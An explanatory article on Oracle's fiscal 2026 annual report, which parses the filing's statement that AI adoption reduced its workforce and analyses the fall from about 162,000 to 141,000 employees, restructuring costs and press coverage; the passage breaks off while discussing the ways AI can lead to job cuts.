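# Oracle's June 2026 annual report and its statement that AI adoption reduced its workforce

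## What is Oracle's annual report, and what led up to the June 2026 edition?

On 22 June 2026 Oracle, an American software and cloud computing company, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that using AI across its operations had reduced its workforce and might continue to do so. The statement is a single sentence ("the AI sentence") in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). In the same report, Oracle reported about 141,000 full-time employees, down from about 162,000 a year earlier.

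The report covers Oracle's fiscal year 2026, which ran from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. Oracle cut jobs several times that year, and most of what the public learned about the cuts at the time came from sources other than the company.

### What Oracle sells

Larry Ellison founded Oracle in 1977 and is its executive chair and chief technology officer. The company's best-known product is its database software, which banks, hospitals and governments use to store and search their records. Oracle also sells servers, consulting, software for accounting, personnel and supply chains, and a hospital records system it acquired with the health technology company Cerner. Under Oracle's older business model, a customer buys a license, runs the software on its own machines and pays Oracle for support.

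The newer way is the cloud, where Oracle runs the machines in data centers and customers pay to use them or the software on them. Oracle reported that cloud sales made up 37% of its revenue in fiscal 2024, 43% in fiscal 2025 and 51% in fiscal 2026. Cloud infrastructure, which means renting out computing power, storage and networks, grew from 35% of cloud revenue in fiscal 2024 to 53% in fiscal 2026. Infrastructure therefore went from about an eighth of Oracle's total revenue to more than a quarter.

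AI developers account for much of that growth because they need many specialized chips to train and run their models. The Reuters story *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise* (Babu, 2026) described Oracle as long a smaller contender in the cloud market that became a major one within a year, partly because of a $300 billion deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also customers. But Oracle has to build or lease data centers before it can rent them out, and investors had begun to worry about how it would pay for them. Nearly all the press coverage of the job cuts mentions this worry.

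### What a 10-K contains

A Form 10-K is the annual report that a US-listed company must file with the SEC (foreign companies mostly use a different form). The SEC prescribes its numbered items, so a reader who knows one company's 10-K can find their way around another's. Oracle's is more than a hundred pages long. The main readers are investors, stock analysts and lenders, and journalists search the big companies' reports for news. Anyone can read them for free on the SEC's website.

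Item 1 describes what the company sells, who its customers are, and who it competes with. Oracle's Item 1 also gives the number of people the company employed at the end of the fiscal year, broken down by line of business and between the United States and other countries. The figure of 141,000 comes from that passage.

Item 1A of the report contains the risk factors, which describe things that could harm the company or its investors. Oracle's take up about nineteen pages and range from cyberattacks to exchange rates. At the start, Oracle warns that the list is not exhaustive and asks readers to weigh the risks before they invest. Because risk factors are meant to warn, they may mention past events but don't necessarily measure them or give a full account of the year. The statement that AI adoption reduced Oracle's workforce appears in a risk factor about the disruption that restructurings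 can cause.

Item 7 is management's discussion and analysis, usually shortened to MD&A. In it, management explains the year's results, including why revenue rose, which costs grew, and how the company used its cash. It is the natural place to look for causes and their dollar amounts.

Item 8 covers the financial statements, which an outside accounting firm has audited, and the notes that explain them. Oracle puts the statements at the back of the document, under Item 15, and Item 8 does little more than refer readers there. Note 7 covers restructuring.

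Between annual reports, a company files a shorter Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its fiscal year, and a Form 8-K for certain events, such as an earnings release. The quarterly accounts get less scrutiny than the annual ones. Every financial statement in Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025), which covers the three months to 31 August 2025, is labelled "unaudited".

### How a restructuring plan works

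Large companies usually account for layoffs together, under a single plan. Management approves the plan, estimates its total cost, and records the expense in stages as the cuts go ahead. Most of the expense is severance pay. Oracle ran such a plan in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and had nearly finished it when fiscal 2026 began.

The next plan, the 2026 Restructuring Plan, first appeared in the notes to that September 2025 quarterly report. Oracle (2025) wrote that management had approved and begun the plan during the quarter, and estimated that it would cost up to $1.6 billion. By 31 August, the company had recorded $415 million of that as an expense. It had paid $62 million in cash and still owed $353 million, mostly to departing employees.

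So a single plan can have several dollar figures at once, and press reports sometimes confuse them. The $1.6 billion was the ceiling for the whole plan, while the $415 million was the cost of the steps Oracle had taken so far. The note has no count of jobs. Management can also raise the ceiling partway through a plan, as Oracle's did the following March.

According to the note, the plan was meant to improve efficiency in light of Oracle's acquisitions and "certain other operational activities". The note did not mention AI.

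### The cuts and what Oracle said about them

The first reported cuts of fiscal 2026 came in August 2025, in Oracle's cloud unit. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Cuts Cloud Division Jobs Amid Surge in AI Spending* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Oracle had told the affected workers it had eliminated their roles. More than 150 of the jobs were in the Seattle area. Some of the cuts were related to performance, and the unit was still hiring.

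Firmer numbers came from notices under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires larger US employers to give advance warning of mass layoffs. TechRadar's *Oracle cuts hundreds of jobs as AI push continues* reported 161 jobs in the Seattle notice and 143 in one for Redwood City, California. The notices are precise, but each covers only certain sites, and some cuts may not appear in any notice. Oracle had not commented, and the total remained unknown, according to Storyboard18's *Oracle cuts more than 150 jobs in cloud unit*.

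A larger figure followed within weeks. Eurofound, a European Union agency that tracks big restructurings, has an entry dated 5 September 2025 for a plan to cut more than 3,000 Oracle jobs worldwide. The plan included 404 cuts in Romania, with others in the United States, India, the Philippines and Canada. The entry lists Oracle Health and the cloud infrastructure division, then Oracle's fastest-growing business, among the units affected.

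The investment bank TD Cowen suggested in a research note that Oracle might cut up to 30,000 jobs, as Capacity's *Could Oracle cut 30,000 jobs to fund AI data centre growth?* (2026) reported on 2 February. The bank thought that the OpenAI deal could require $156 billion of capital spending, and that layoffs could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. This was an outside analyst's view of what Oracle might do, published about two months before the largest round of cuts, but the 30,000 figure was later presented much more like a fact.

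On 5 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle was planning to cut thousands of jobs. Ford (2026), in *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch*, described the cuts as part of Oracle's effort to manage its cash while it expanded its data centers for AI. They would reach across the company and go further than its usual rolling layoffs, and could start that month. Some would fall on kinds of work that Oracle expected to need less of because of AI. Oracle was also reviewing many of the open positions in its cloud division, which in effect slowed or froze hiring there. Babu wrote that Oracle declined to comment when Reuters asked about the plans.

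Five days later Oracle published its third-quarter results, which did discuss AI and staffing, but not layoffs. Oracle (2026) said AI models had become so efficient at writing code that it had been restructuring its product development teams into smaller groups, which could build more software "in less time with fewer people". This statement covered only the people who write Oracle's software, and the company presented it to investors as good news, because it meant more products at a lower cost. In a remark that MyJoyOnline reprinted from the BBC, Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, had also said that AI coding tools let smaller engineering teams deliver more.

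The next day, 11 March, Oracle filed its quarterly report and raised the ceiling of the 2026 Restructuring Plan from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion. It had recorded $982 million in costs under the plan by 28 February, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026). Oracle had therefore recorded nearly half the enlarged plan's cost before the layoffs that made headlines at the end of March, so those layoffs were only part of the year's restructuring.

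Those layoffs began on Tuesday 31 March. The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026) reported that employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and elsewhere received emails signed "Oracle Leadership" at about six in the morning local time. Neither their managers nor the personnel department had warned them, and Oracle immediately cut off their access to its systems. FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push* (2026) quoted a passage of the email from Business Insider, which attributed the decision to "Oracle's current business needs" and "a broader organizational change" and did not mention AI.

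How many people got the email? Oracle did not say, and the estimates that filled the gap differ threefold:

- "Thousands" was CNBC's word, on the authority of two people familiar with the matter.
- The figure of 10,000 came from one employee, who had noticed a drop in the number of colleagues active on Slack, Oracle's internal messaging system. The BBC's *Thousands lose their jobs in deep cuts at tech giant Oracle* (2026) was open about this. It added that nobody knew whether the cuts had anything to do with Oracle's spending on AI.
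- The range of 20,000 to 30,000 was TD Cowen's. The Next Web equated it with roughly 18% of the workforce, which fits only the top of the range (20,000 would be about 12%).

None of these figures is an actual count. The Slack figure at least reflects something observed that day, but the BBC got it from one employee, and people can become inactive on Slack for many reasons. TD Cowen's upper figure was already circulating in February, so its reappearance after the emails doesn't mean anyone had confirmed it.

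Oracle again disclosed only a local figure. A WARN notice filed that Tuesday listed 491 layoffs in Washington state, according to Pattanaik (2026), in *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending*. They were to take effect on 1 June, the day after the fiscal year closed. Oracle declined to comment to the BBC, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Oracle Cuts Thousands of Jobs in Latest Sign of Tough Times* reported that the company had not said publicly how many jobs it had cut.

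Oracle announced its full-year results on 10 June. Revenue had reached a record $67.4 billion, and cloud infrastructure sales in the final quarter, March to May, were 93% higher than a year before. In the release, Oracle (2026) came closest to mentioning the layoffs when it credited the quarter's rise in adjusted operating income to strong revenue growth and "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter". The release did not specify the actions or give a headcount.

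The 10-K followed twelve days later, with the first official count of the workforce in a year. It also extended the link between AI and staffing from product development, as in the March results, to Oracle's operations in general. By the next morning, *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (Moon, 2026) had treated the entire drop from 162,000 to 141,000 employees as layoffs. The drop is a net reduction, which also reflects resignations, retirements and new hires.

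## What does the filing say about AI and job cuts, word for word?

Oracle explains its job cuts in three places in the 10-K: the risk factor on workforce restructurings, Note 7 to the financial statements, and the MD&A paragraphs on restructuring expenses. AI appears in the risk factor and Note 7, in somewhat different terms, but not in the MD&A paragraphs.

### The risk factor

The risk factor is headed "Our periodic workforce restructurings and reorganizations can be disruptive". Below the heading, Oracle wrote that it has made, and "will continue to make", adjustments to its workforce under a restructuring plan. The reasons it gave were changes in management, products and strategies, as well as performance issues, acquisitions, and "other internal and external considerations". It added that it might start new plans.

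The sentence about AI comes next and begins "In addition". It refers to "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations", which Oracle wrote "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

In the part about the past, Oracle stated plainly that adopting AI had resulted in job losses, not that it might lead to them or was one factor in them. But the sentence gives no number, so it would be true whether AI had removed two hundred jobs or fifteen thousand.

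The sentence has no dates either. It was new in June 2026, so it is probably about fiscal 2026, but in the risk factor Oracle did not connect it to that year's fall in headcount.

"Reductions" is also a broader word than "layoffs", since a company can reduce its workforce by not replacing people who leave. Some of the jobs that AI removed at Oracle may therefore have disappeared without a layoff. It is unclear whether Oracle meant a net reduction, because AI could have removed jobs in one department while the company hired for new ones in another.

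In the rest of the risk factor, Oracle warns that restructurings can disrupt its business by raising costs, lowering productivity, damaging morale, leaving some roles short of skilled people, and losing the knowledge of experienced employees. The expected savings may also come late or not at all. These warnings begin with the words "These types of restructurings", directly after the AI sentence, so they seem to cover reductions due to AI as well. In March, by contrast, Oracle had presented its smaller product teams as good news.

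### "Will continue" and "may continue"

Oracle wrote only that workforce reductions due to AI "may continue". It used "will continue" for adjustments under its restructuring plan. Oracle doesn't list AI among the reasons for those adjustments, although "other internal and external considerations", which it does list, could cover almost anything.

Oracle could be more certain about the plan because it was still unfinished when the fiscal year closed, with about $300 million of the estimated cost still to come. More adjustments would therefore follow regardless of what happened with AI. Oracle published no comparable budget for AI-related reductions.

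"May continue" is weak evidence of what Oracle expects, because the company uses the same kind of wording for very different risks. Restructurings "have resulted, and may in the future result" in higher costs. After a cyberattack, Oracle has "incurred and may continue to incur" significant expenses. Lawyers usually write this way about a risk that has already come true once, so the wording doesn't show whether Oracle is planning further AI cuts or thinks they are unlikely.

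Oracle also did not write that the cuts will grow as it uses more AI. Nothing in the risk factor links the size of the reductions to how much AI the company uses. A reader may well infer that such a link is likely, given how fast the technology is improving.

The two sentences also use different nouns, "adjustments" for the plan and "reductions" for AI. In principle an adjustment could be a transfer or even a new hire, but Oracle uses the words loosely, so the difference may not mean much. In the next risk factor, on hiring and keeping employees, it wrote that "adjustments to our workforce" may bring expenses "associated with workforce reductions".

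Press reports varied in how closely they kept to the filing's wording. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year and its SEC filing explicitly blames AI* (2026), published the day after Oracle filed, is right that Oracle explicitly named AI as a cause. But the headline implies that AI accounted for all 21,000 job cuts, and the article calls the filing the "most candid admission yet that AI is replacing jobs at scale", although Oracle did not say how many jobs AI had replaced. GDN Online (2026) more carefully described the restructuring as "partly driven" by the adoption of AI, and also reported the other reasons for workforce adjustments that Oracle lists in the risk factor.

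### Note 7

In Note 7, Oracle formally describes the 2026 Restructuring Plan. It says its management approved, began and added to the plan during the year. The aims were to carry out "certain strategic measures" and to improve efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". The sentence ends with a vague reference to "other operational activities".

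The risk factor presents AI as the cause of job reductions, while Note 7 presents it as a way to make the company more efficient and describes the plan without mentioning jobs. Because Oracle adopted AI under the same plan, and most of the plan's cost is severance pay, it is reasonable to infer that AI led to job cuts. But nobody could show from Note 7 alone that any particular employee lost their job because of AI.

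The word "including" makes AI one of several ways the plan was meant to improve efficiency, and Oracle didn't rank them or specify AI's share. Oracle also limited the scope to "certain functions", which it didn't name, whereas the risk factor has the broader phrase "across our operations". Both phrases can be accurate if Oracle uses AI throughout the company but made it part of the restructuring only in some departments.

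It is unclear whether the AI-related reductions were part of the plan or additional to it. In the risk factor, Oracle discussed the plan first and then introduced AI with "In addition", which suggests that the AI reductions were separate. In Note 7, it included AI adoption in the plan. Both could be true. Some employees may have received severance under the plan because of AI, while elsewhere Oracle left vacancies open because AI had made the work quicker. Oracle may also have used "In addition" only as a transition between sentences.

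If all the AI-related reductions took place under the plan, its severance cost is an upper limit on what Oracle paid the people who lost their jobs to AI. If some took place outside the plan, that limit doesn't cover the whole effect on the workforce. Because AI is part of the plan, some of the adjustments that "will continue" could also turn out to be reductions due to AI, which affects the distinction between "will" and "may". Oracle left this open, so a headline that it has promised more AI cuts would go beyond what it wrote.

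### The MD&A

In the MD&A, Oracle wrote that the 2026 Restructuring Plan was meant to improve "efficiencies in our operations", and that most of the plan's initiatives served its "continued emphasis in developing, marketing, selling and delivering our cloud-based offerings". It also said that investments in the cloud business, including its newer infrastructure, had offset some of the savings. This account of the plan doesn't mention AI, but it refers readers to Note 7, which does.

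According to this passage, the majority of the initiatives were about the cloud, but AI could still have played more than a small part. An emphasis on cloud products describes what Oracle wants its workforce to do, and the adoption of AI describes one way of doing it with fewer people, so an initiative could easily involve both. "Majority" also refers to initiatives, which may be large or small, rather than to jobs.

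The age of the passage is another reason for caution. The two sentences about the cloud had already appeared, word for word, in the quarterly report that Oracle filed in September 2025, when the plan was at most a few months old. Oracle later enlarged the plan and carried out the large layoffs of March 2026, then used the same two sentences to describe the result. They are therefore poor evidence of how management saw the whole year in June 2026.

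Oracle revised the text around the cloud sentences but left those sentences unchanged and did not add any mention of AI. In September it had written that its restructuring plans were often connected with "acquisition integration strategies", meaning absorbing companies it had bought. By June it had replaced this with a more general reference to strategic initiatives and operational efficiencies. Oracle may have made a considered decision about what belonged in the MD&A, or it may have reused old text, which is common in documents of this kind.

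### What changed from the previous year

The risk factor in Oracle's June 2025 annual report had the same heading and much of the same text. The table shows the main changes, including one in the next risk factor.

| Subject | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | "We periodically restructure" | "We have an existing restructuring plan in place" and "will continue to make" adjustments |
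| New plans | No mention | Oracle "may initiate new restructuring plans in the future" |
| Job reductions due to AI | No mention | They have happened and "may continue" |
| Productivity | "temporarily reduced productivity while employees adjust to the restructuring" | "reduced productivity" |
| Retraining for AI tools (next risk factor) | No mention | Oracle "may not be successful in reskilling current employees" |

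The change in the first row is partly an update. In June 2025, Oracle was between two restructuring plans, so a general remark about periodic restructuring was accurate. A year later, it was in the middle of a much larger plan, and "will continue" reflects that. Oracle would probably have written something similar even if it had never used AI.

The AI sentence is a more deliberate addition. In it, Oracle says that AI has already had its own effect on the workforce. The company could have added AI to its list of reasons for adjusting its workforce in two or three words, and few people would have noticed, but that list, which runs from management changes to acquisitions, is identical in the two years.

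In its 2025 warning about productivity, Oracle described the loss as temporary and gave a reason to expect a recovery, which was that employees would adjust. In 2026 it removed both the word "temporary" and the reason. Oracle didn't say the loss would be permanent, but it no longer offered any assurance that productivity would recover.

Oracle also wrote that implementing AI tools "may require new skills and capabilities", which its current employees might not manage to learn. So the company expects AI to change some jobs as well as remove others. Failed retraining could also lead to further departures, though Oracle did not draw that connection. In the same risk factor, within a page of reporting that it had shed thousands of employees, Oracle said that people with expertise in AI computing had become increasingly difficult to recruit and keep.

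Oracle also added AI to its cybersecurity warnings. It wrote that the use of AI could introduce new risks or accelerate existing ones, and that outsiders might manipulate AI systems or use them for more sophisticated attacks. The sentence linking AI to job cuts was therefore part of a wider revision of the risk factors. Unlike the cybersecurity additions, which concern possible events, it describes workforce reductions that had already happened.

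### When AI entered the wording

Oracle's quarterly reports help narrow down when its explanation of the restructuring plan changed. In the report for the quarter to 30 November, Oracle (2025) gave the same explanation as in September, acquisitions and "certain other operational activities", and changed only the period, from the first quarter of the fiscal year to the first half. By then it had recorded $826 million of costs under the plan, about 46% of the total for the year, without mentioning AI in its published description of the plan.

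Oracle did not change its risk factors in those reports either. Both referred readers to the risk factors in the June 2025 annual report and added no update on the workforce. The SEC requires quarterly reports to include only material changes to the annual list. So in December 2025, after several rounds of layoffs, the risk factor on restructuring still had the June wording, in which Oracle restructured "periodically" and lost productivity only temporarily.

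Oracle's March 2026 results release mentioned AI in connection with product development. CRN covered the quarterly report that followed, but took its material on AI from the earnings call, not the filing. Oracle therefore added AI to its description of the plan after the December report and no later than 22 June.

A comparison of the old and new descriptions gives a hint of how it happened. In the 10-K, Oracle removed the acquisitions and put in the strategic measures and the adoption of AI. The "other operational activities" at the end of the new sentence are a remnant of the old one, which explains why they fit so awkwardly. Oracle also added that management had "further supplemented" the plan, which must refer to the larger ceiling. (The older restructuring plan, which Oracle describes just below in the same note, still has the explanation about acquisitions.)

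AI may have been a reason for the additional cuts, with Oracle rewriting the description when it enlarged the plan. In that case, AI had little to do with the layoffs of August and September 2025. Or AI may have been part of the plan since the summer of 2025, under "certain other operational activities", and Oracle became willing to name it only later. The new description covers the whole plan, so it doesn't separate the original cuts from the later ones.

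By September 2026, Oracle had also added restructuring to the short list of risks at the end of its results releases. The 10 September release lists disruptions from workforce restructurings between cybersecurity breaches and unfavorable legal proceedings, an item that was not in the March release. Oracle does not mention AI in the new item, so the change shows that the company now counts restructuring among its main risks, but not whether it still connects job cuts with AI.

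Oracle's quarterly reports usually refer readers back to the latest annual report for risk factors, which include the AI sentence. If the first quarterly report of fiscal 2027, covering June to August 2026, referred back to the June 10-K in this way, the sentence remained in effect without being repeated. But Oracle writes out its description of the plan again each quarter and can change it each time. Oracle won't have to decide whether to repeat, change or drop the AI sentence until its next annual report, due in mid-2027.

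### What Oracle left out

Oracle did not disclose how many jobs AI had removed, even as a percentage or range, in any of the three passages. Note 7 includes a detailed table of costs, but Oracle divided them among cloud and software, hardware, services and "other". Severance for an employee whose work an AI tool took over would be in the same line as severance for a colleague whose product Oracle had discontinued. In the MD&A, Oracle attributed a $320 million fall in sales and marketing expenses mainly to lower employee-related costs, but did not explain why those costs were lower.

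Oracle also doesn't name the affected roles. "Across our operations" could mean anyone from programmers to accountants, and "certain functions" is hardly more specific. In March, Oracle at least named product development. Its June statement is broader and harder to check. If Oracle released the figures, an outsider could compare the size of a product team before and after the company introduced coding tools, but it is difficult to know what to compare for "operations".

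Oracle did not define "AI technologies" in these passages. The term could cover programs that write code, chatbots that answer support requests, or older kinds of automation relabeled as AI. On the March earnings call, Oracle executive Mike Sicilia said the company was adopting AI coding tools "very rapidly", according to CRN. Oracle also reported that it had delivered more than 1,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision, in the applications it sells. That count left out the agents Oracle uses internally, which are the ones that would matter for its own workforce.

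Oracle said only that AI "may" lead to further workforce reductions, and gave no figure or timetable. By contrast, it estimated the total cost of the restructuring plan and wrote that it expects its cloud and software expenses to keep growing "during fiscal 2027 and in the next few fiscal years" as it builds more data centers.

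## How many jobs went, what did it cost, and what has happened since?

Oracle's workforce shrank by about 21,000 people, or 13%, during fiscal 2026. Oracle didn't publish that figure itself. It is the difference between the headcounts in the company's 2025 and 2026 annual reports: about 162,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2025 and about 141,000 on 31 May 2026.

Both headcounts are approximate. Oracle appears to round to the nearest thousand, so the real fall could be from 20,000 to 22,000. The counts also leave out contractors and part-time staff.

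### Why the 21,000 is not a count of layoffs

Because the fall is a net reduction, the number of layoffs also depends on how many people joined and how many left of their own accord. As a formula:

layoffs = net reduction + new hires − resignations and retirements

Oracle didn't disclose how many people it hired or how many resigned, so the number of layoffs could be well above or below 21,000. For example, if 10,000 people resigned or retired during the year, Oracle would have finished with 141,000 employees whether it hired 5,000 people and laid off 16,000 or hired 15,000 and laid off 26,000.

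Buying or selling businesses probably had little effect on Oracle's headcount during the year. Its goodwill, which is roughly what it paid for acquired businesses beyond the value of their separate assets, began and ended the year at about $62 billion. A large purchase or sale would normally have changed that figure.

Oracle appears to have been hiring while it cut jobs. It said in the annual report that it had filled 20% of its open non-entry-level positions internally, down from 29% the year before. Outsiders presumably took most of the others, though some may have stayed vacant. Oracle didn't give the number of positions.

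Departures also seem to have risen, judging by how many shares employees lost. Oracle grants employees shares that it hands over in stages, generally over four years, and those who leave normally lose the shares they have not yet received. Oracle canceled 12 million such shares in fiscal 2026, about 10% of those outstanding at the start of the year, up from 7 million, or 5%, in fiscal 2025. The higher rate is consistent with a year of heavy layoffs, but people who resign also lose their shares.

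Oracle's count of 141,000 employees is as of 31 May. The 491 layoffs it announced in Washington state in March were to take effect a day later, on 1 June. If those employees were still on the payroll on 31 May, the count includes them, and their departure will not show up until the next annual count.

Many headlines besides Moon's omitted these distinctions. Tom's Hardware used the phrase "21,000 full-time positions already eliminated" in the headline of *Oracle plans more layoffs*. A Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail more carefully reported that the total workforce had declined by about 21,000 employees.

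The net fall of 21,000 in Oracle's headcount over the year helps in judging estimates of the March layoffs, which ranged from 10,000 to 30,000. If Oracle laid off 30,000 people, either its hires exceeded resignations and retirements by at least 9,000, or thousands of the people it laid off stayed on the payroll past 31 May. A hiring surplus of that size seems unlikely given Bloomberg's report that Oracle had in effect slowed or frozen hiring in its cloud division. The 30,000 figure therefore looks too high, although the headcounts aren't enough to determine the right number.

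### Where the falls were largest

Oracle divides its headcount by line of business and, separately, between the United States and other countries.

| | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
| Cloud and software | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
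| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33% |
| **Total** | **162,000** | **141,000** | **−21,000** | **−13%** |
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
| International | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |

Research and development lost the most people, and together with sales and marketing it accounts for 13,000 of the 21,000 jobs lost. But research and development was Oracle's largest department, with 31% of the workforce, and its 14% fall is barely above the company's average. Sales and marketing lost a disproportionate share, with 19% of the employees in May 2025 and 29% of the reduction.

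The steepest percentage fall in the table, for hardware, is the least reliable because the headcounts are rounded to the nearest thousand. A fall from 2,600 people to 2,400 would appear as a fall from 3,000 to 2,000. The cloud and software figures may not be comparable between years. Oracle called that category "cloud services and license support operations" in 2025, and may have moved some employees into or out of it when it changed the name.

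The United States had 36% of Oracle's employees at the start of the year and accounted for 43% of the reduction, so most of the reduction was in other countries. These figures are all net, and a transfer between departments counts as a loss in one and a gain in the other.

### What the restructuring cost

Restructuring cost Oracle $1,779 million, about six times the $299 million it cost in fiscal 2025. Most reports gave the cost as $1.84 billion, which the Cyprus Mail described as severance payments and other exit costs. That figure is the total of the expense line "restructuring and other" ($1,838 million), which also includes $59 million of other operating expenses.

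Oracle recorded slightly more than that, $1,804 million, under the 2026 Restructuring Plan. The year's total was lower because Oracle also reduced its cost estimates for older restructuring plans by $25 million.

Nearly half of the year's expense came in its last three months. Oracle recorded $415 million under the plan in the first quarter, $411 million in the second and, as CRN reported, $156 million in the third. That leaves $822 million for the fourth quarter, from March to May, which included the layoffs of 31 March.

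By 31 May Oracle had paid $1,236 million in cash under the plan and still owed $567 million. The recorded cost includes $164 million that came from revisions to Oracle's earlier estimates rather than new cuts.

In Note 7, Oracle also put the plan's expected total cost at $2,103 million and split the amounts by business. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two.

| In $ million | Recorded by 31 May 2026 | Expected in total | Still to come |
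|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | 659 | 786 | 127 |
| Hardware | 78 | 83 | 5 |
| Services | 307 | 399 | 92 |
| Other | 760 | 835 | 75 |
| **Total** | **1,804** | **2,103** | **299** |

The largest recorded amount, 42% of the total, is under "other", which Oracle says covers severance for employees outside its three operating segments and certain other costs of the plan. It probably includes severance for research and development, which is not one of those segments. Oracle doesn't break the amount down, so readers can't calculate the cost per job lost in each business or compare, say, the cost of laying off a programmer with that of laying off a salesperson.

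### A rough cost per job

For the company as a whole, dividing the recorded cost of $1,804 million by the net reduction of 21,000 jobs gives about $86,000 a job. At that rate, the $299 million that Oracle had not yet recorded would pay for about 3,500 more job cuts.

The result is only indicative, mainly because severance goes to people who were laid off, while the 21,000 is a net figure. The $86,000 doesn't affect the result. Because $299 million is 16.6% of $1,804 million, the assumption is simply that the rest of the plan will remove 16.6% as many jobs as the first part did. The estimate falls to about 2,500 if Oracle laid off 15,000 people in fiscal 2026 and rises to about 5,000 if it laid off 30,000.

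The method also assumes that future job cuts will cost as much per job as past ones. Severance usually depends on salary, length of service and local law, and the remaining money is distributed differently from the money already recorded. Cloud and software, combined with services, accounts for 54% of the recorded cost but 73% of the remainder. Some of the plan pays for ending contracts, which removes no Oracle jobs, and some of the $299 million could go to further cost revisions for people who had already left.

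Finally, the $2.1 billion was an estimate that management could change, and in September it did.

### What has happened since June 2026

*Oracle employees face new layoff threat months after March job cuts* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported on 12 August that employees could face another round of layoffs as the company moved to reduce its payroll. Also in August, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that some teams would shrink by a double-digit percentage.

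Until then, restructuring had been fairly limited in the new fiscal year. Oracle (2026) reported "restructuring and other" costs of $94 million for June to August, down from $415 million in the same quarter of 2025. It did not give a headcount or announce layoffs in the release, which was published on 10 September.

The results give a first idea of what the earlier cuts saved. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, Oracle spent $252 million less on sales and marketing, $90 million less on research and development, and $47 million less on services. The total is $389 million, or about $1.6 billion a year at that rate.

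Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*, repeated TD Cowen's far higher estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion a year in payroll savings. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The expense lines include more than pay, any savings on cloud staff are hidden in a category that grew by 77% as Oracle expanded its data centers, and TD Cowen's estimate was for up to 30,000 jobs. Still, $8 billion across 21,000 jobs would be about $380,000 per job, which seems too high for a workforce that is mostly outside the United States.

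On Friday 11 September, the day after the results, Oracle again raised the cost ceiling of its 2026 Restructuring Plan, by about $700 million to roughly $2.8 billion. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *一边加码AI投入一边努力控费！甲骨文(ORCL.US)2026财年重组成本再增7亿美元* (2026) that Oracle made the increase after the August quarter ended and still linked part of the plan's costs to introducing AI in some functions. Stanciuc quoted Oracle as saying the money was for "additional actions that we expect to take".

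Oracle used nearly the same words about enlarging its previous plan in fiscal 2025, so the wording is less informative than the amounts. Oracle recorded $746 million under the previous plan over two fiscal years, while the ceiling of the current plan has risen by $1.2 billion from $1.6 billion in September 2025.

Some reports misread the new $2.8 billion ceiling. Stanciuc called it a reserve, and Free Press Journal's *Oracle To Spend $700 Million To Expand Job Cuts* described it as restructuring expenses that Oracle had disclosed. Oracle had recorded only $1.8 billion of that amount by the end of May. Even if all $94 million of the June to August expense was for the plan, about $900 million was still unrecorded.

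That is half of what Oracle recorded under the plan in all of fiscal 2026. At $86,000 a job, it would correspond to a further net reduction of about 10,500 jobs, but this estimate has all the weaknesses of the earlier one and also assumes that Oracle uses the full amount.

The next layoffs began on Monday 14 September, one working day after the filing. According to Stanciuc, Business Insider had spoken to three affected employees and seen a copy of the email. In it, Oracle said it was cutting their jobs because of "a broader organizational change" and that Monday was their last day. This explanation is much like the one in the March emails, and again the quoted passages don't mention AI.

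*Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) draws on dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who identified themselves as former Oracle employees. They had worked in functions including engineering and customer success, and in the cloud infrastructure division, Cerner and NetSuite, a business software company that Oracle owns. The posts show that the cuts were spread widely but not how many there were, because only some people announce a layoff on LinkedIn. Engineers may do so more often than, say, accountants.

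Some of the work may continue outside Oracle. Rhos Dyke leads the Oracle practice at Acropolis Advisors, which sells and installs Oracle's products. He told Millward that the layoffs could send more work to partners like his firm. A job that moves to a partner is no longer in Oracle's headcount, even though somebody still does the work.

Hale (2026) reported in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* that Oracle was also still hiring for AI and data center roles. The workforce may therefore shrink by less than the number laid off in September, and its makeup may change more than its size.

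Oracle did not disclose how many people it laid off in this round. Two weeks later, on 28 September, the Russian technology publisher Открытые системы reported in *Oracle закладывает дальнейший рост расходов на реструктуризацию* (2026) that the company had still made no public statement about the layoffs. The quarterly report for September to November, which Oracle normally files in December, should show how much of the remaining $900 million the company has recorded since. It probably won't contain a headcount, because Oracle gives that figure in its annual report. The next headcount, as of 31 May 2027, is due in mid-2027.

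## How much of the reduction can be put down to AI?

Based on the public evidence, AI could have taken over anywhere from a few percent to more than half of the 21,000 jobs. Oracle has not said what the share is. The range is wide partly because data are missing and partly because people mean different things when they say a company cut a job "because of AI".

### Three ways AI can lead to a job cut

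The most familiar way AI can reduce a workforce is replacement, where it does work that an employee used to do. If seven programmers with AI coding tools can write as much software as ten could before, the company may lay off three.

A company can also cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work, before it has seen AI do it. The remaining staff then have to do that work until the tools are good enough, and if the tools fall short, the company may have to hire again.

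The last way AI can lead to job cuts is through financing. A company building AI data centers needs a great deal of money and can get some of it by cutting payroll. Software does not take over the work of the employees who leave, and their jobs may have had nothing to do with AI.

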